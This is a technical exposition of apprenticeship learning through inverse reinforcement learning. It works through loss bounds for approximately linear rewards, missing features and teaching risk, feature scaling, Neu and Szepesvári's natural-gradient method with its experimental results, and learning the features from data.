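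The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* objects that the algorithm plans an approximate policy in an approximate model. The test on the real system provides some protection because it measures the combined effect of both approximations. However, it does not show which one caused a poor result, and more transition data will not fix a poor planner.

The method should also work with unknown reward weights if the apprentice tests every feature total instead of the reward. If a policy matches the expert in the model but not in reality, the mismatch again shows where the model is wrong. The apprentice can also explore first, as in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, where the learned model has to predict the value of every policy under every reward.

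### A reward that is only roughly linear

Now suppose that the transition model is right but the reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features:

R*(s) = w·φ(s) + r(s), with |r(s)| ≤ ε_R in every state.

The value of a policy is then

V(π) = w·μ(π) + E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) ],

and the last term lies between −ε_R/(1−γ) and ε_R/(1−γ). If the apprentice's feature totals match the expert's exactly, only the difference between their last terms remains, which is at most 2ε_R/(1−γ). Abbeel and Ng describe this loss in 2004 as O(ε_R), or "graceful degradation", which hides the horizon. Syed and Schapire state the factor 1/(1−γ) in their theorem, and Syed proves it in the same way.

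At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 in each state's reward can therefore cause a loss of 10. The factor cannot be removed in general. If two states have the same features, the expert may stay in the one where r is 0.05 while the apprentice stays in the one where r is −0.05, which gives a loss of exactly 10.

The bound uses the largest error in any state, however rarely a policy visits it. An error of 0.5 in a state that both drivers occupy for 1% of the discounted time can cause a loss of at most 1, while the bound allows 100.

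### A missing feature

A missing feature can make the error much larger. Suppose C is closed again and D, with features (0.5, 0.5), is open. The true reward also depends on an unlisted feature, danger to pedestrians, which is 1 at D and 0 elsewhere. The true weights are (0.2, 0.2, −0.6). The expert chooses A and B equally often and earns 0.2. An apprentice that always goes to D matches the expert's average on both listed features exactly but earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

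More demonstrations do not help, because the apprentice already has the expert's exact totals. The closest linear reward has weights (−0.1, −0.1), which gives an error of size 0.3 at every destination, positive at A and B and negative at D. The discounts from step 1 onward sum to 1, so the apprentice can lose at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and it loses exactly that amount.

The demonstrations contain evidence against D, since the expert never goes there, but Abbeel and Ng's algorithms discard it when they reduce the demonstrations to feature totals. Behavior cloning would copy the expert's choices and lose nothing. The maximum-entropy method would go to D in a third of runs and lose 0.2.

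MWAL can discard the expert's caution as if it were a mistake. Suppose that C is open and the danger is at C instead. Going to C does better than the expert on both listed features, so MWAL's policy always goes there and earns −0.36. MWAL is guaranteed to do at least nearly as well as the expert only when the reward depends only on the listed features.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with five cells in a row, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can observe only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes right and then alternates between the two rightmost cells. A learner that goes left and alternates between the two leftmost cells spends the same amount of time in the middle, so it matches the teacher on the observed feature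 but gets the opposite reward.

A less successful demonstration is safer in this case. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst deterministic policy that matches the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, and the learner then loses far less than it could after a more successful demonstration.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the teaching risk ρ, the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner cannot see. They scale the whole vector to length 1. If the learner sees some features and misses others, ρ is the length of the vector of missing weights. When the visible totals match to within ε, the loss is less than

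ε + ρD,

where D is the largest distance between the complete feature totals of any two policies. If the learner sees combinations of features instead, ε is divided by a constant that measures how much these combinations shrink differences. In the five-cell example ρ is 1, because the only visible feature has weight 0.

They tested this with the projection algorithm on 20 by 20 grids with 100 features, giving the learner randomly chosen combinations of the features. Results varied less as the teaching risk fell, but the learner often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic. With less discounting, learners needed fewer combinations, since finding one distant rewarding region was enough.

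The teacher also added features one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced ρ most. This worked better than adding random features and almost as well as simulating the learner with every possible addition. But the teacher has to know the true weights to calculate ρ, and a designer who needs apprenticeship learning usually doesn't know them.

### The units of the features

Neu and Szepesvári argue in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first presented in 2007) that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires the correct scale for each feature, so having all the right features may not be enough.

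Suppose that the expert's totals are (0, 5) and the apprentice's are (−0.1, 5), so they are only 0.1 apart. If both features count equally, the apprentice earns 98% of what the expert earns. If one unit of the first feature really counts 100 times as much as one unit of the second, the expert earns 5 and the apprentice 5 − 100 × 0.1 = −5. In general, with λ₁ and λ₂ as the true scales, the ratio of the apprentice's reward to the expert's is

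1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · 0.1/5,

which has no lower limit.

The example is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a limit on the size of the weights in whatever units the apprentice uses. It shows that this assumption matters, so a designer needs a rough upper limit on how much each feature can affect the reward, but not its exact weight. If the apprentice matches all the totals exactly, the match stays exact in any units, so the scale affects only how any remaining error is divided among the features.

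Mixing the features can have the same effect. If the apprentice's two features are φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₁ + 1.01φ₂, they can still represent a reward of φ₂ alone, but only with weights of −100 and 100. A distance of 0.01 between the totals can then mean a loss of 1.41.

Different units can also change MWAL's best policy, but Syed shows that choosing well among tied policies gives some protection. Suppose one policy beats the expert by 0.1 in each of three features, and another beats the expert by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Both have a worst-case advantage of 0.1. If new units double the first two features, the first policy's worst-case advantage is still 0.1, but the second's rises to 0.2. Syed proves that a lexicographically optimal policy, like the second one here, remains a best worst-case choice if all the features with the smallest advantage change in the same way and the others stay above them.

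### Fitting the expert's actions through a reward

Neu and Szepesvári respond to the scaling problem by changing what the apprentice matches. Their method adjusts the reward weights until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the expert. In each step it does the following:

1. It plans for the current weights and obtains the long-term value Q(s,a) of every action.
2. It forms a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where a larger β makes the best action more likely.
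3. It measures the squared difference between these probabilities and the expert's recorded action frequencies, counting each state as often as the expert visited it.
4. It changes the weights in a direction that reduces this difference.

To find the direction, the method must compute how Q changes with each weight. The planned policy's successor features give these rates of change almost everywhere. They are the discounted feature totals that follow each action in each state.

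An ordinary gradient still depends on the units of the features. The natural gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, so with very small steps it follows the same path through the space of policies however the features are scaled or mixed.

Neu and Szepesvári compared the methods on 10 by 10 grids with five random features, using ten demonstrations of 100 steps. They then mixed the features with a random matrix and, in a separate test, added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum. The table shows the average squared difference from the expert's action probabilities. RPROP is a gradient method that adapts its step sizes.

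| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Noisy | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

Mixing the features harmed the plain gradient and maximum margin methods but not the other two. Noise roughly tripled the natural gradient method's error and increased the maximum margin method's error fivefold, although the results varied a lot between runs.

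The measure favors the gradient methods, which are designed to copy the expert's actions. Maximum margin is designed to match the expert's value, which a policy can do with different actions, so the table does not show how much reward any method lost. However, the researchers reported the best of maximum margin's first 100 policies, which helped that method.

They also tested a sailing problem in which the weight for sailing into the wind was −100,000 and the other five were between −1 and −4. When the weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, those five together account for 0.013% of the total. An apprentice can therefore meet a guarantee stated in these units and still get the other five trade-offs wrong. The natural gradient method again agreed with the expert in more states than the maximum margin method did.

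The gradient method has no comparable guarantee on value. The difference it minimizes is not a convex function of the weights, so the search can stop at a poor solution. The method also has to plan again after every change of weights, which Neu and Szepesvári call a significant barrier to using it.

### Learning the features

More recent methods learn the features along with the weights. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for experts that maximize reward plus entropy and whose reward may change over time. It searches for a small number of features that can explain the reward at all times. In one experiment, the true reward combined a feature for a home location with one for a water source, and the method recovered both with less noise than an earlier method.

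If the reward weights never changed, the reward itself would be a single feature that could explain all the behavior, and nothing in the behavior would show how to divide it into home and water. Even when the weights change, the method finds the features only up to a linear mixing, because a compensating change to the weights leaves the reward the same. The researchers therefore had to align the learned features with the true ones before comparing them. An apprentice that matched the learned features by Euclidean distance would still face the scaling problem.

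The guarantees of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire still hold if the features are learned from separate data and stay fixed while the apprentice learns. They then apply to every reward that is linear in the learned features, and a reward that is only within ε_R of linear adds a loss of up to 2ε_R/(1−γ). If the same demonstrations are used to learn the features and to estimate the expert's feature expectations, the bound on sampling error no longer holds as written, because the choice of features may depend on chance patterns in those demonstrations.

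If the features are chosen from a finite list of N candidates, the sample bound holds if the union bound covers the whole list, which replaces ln(2k/δ) with ln(2N/δ). Choosing 64 features from a million candidates then raises the number of demonstrations in Syed and Schapire's bound from 14,126 to about 31,500. A neural network can represent infinitely many features, so its bound needs a measure of the network's complexity instead of N.

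The limits on planning calls also assume fixed features. If the features change between iterations, so does the set of attainable totals, and progress toward the old target may not count toward the new one. The apprentice can still freeze the features at the end and measure the remaining gaps on new demonstrations. This checks the match in the learned features but does not provide a value for ε_R. If the expert looks suboptimal under every weighting, a feature may be missing or the expert may be making mistakes. The example with the dangerous destination D gives no such sign, because A, B and D are equally good under equal weights on the listed features.
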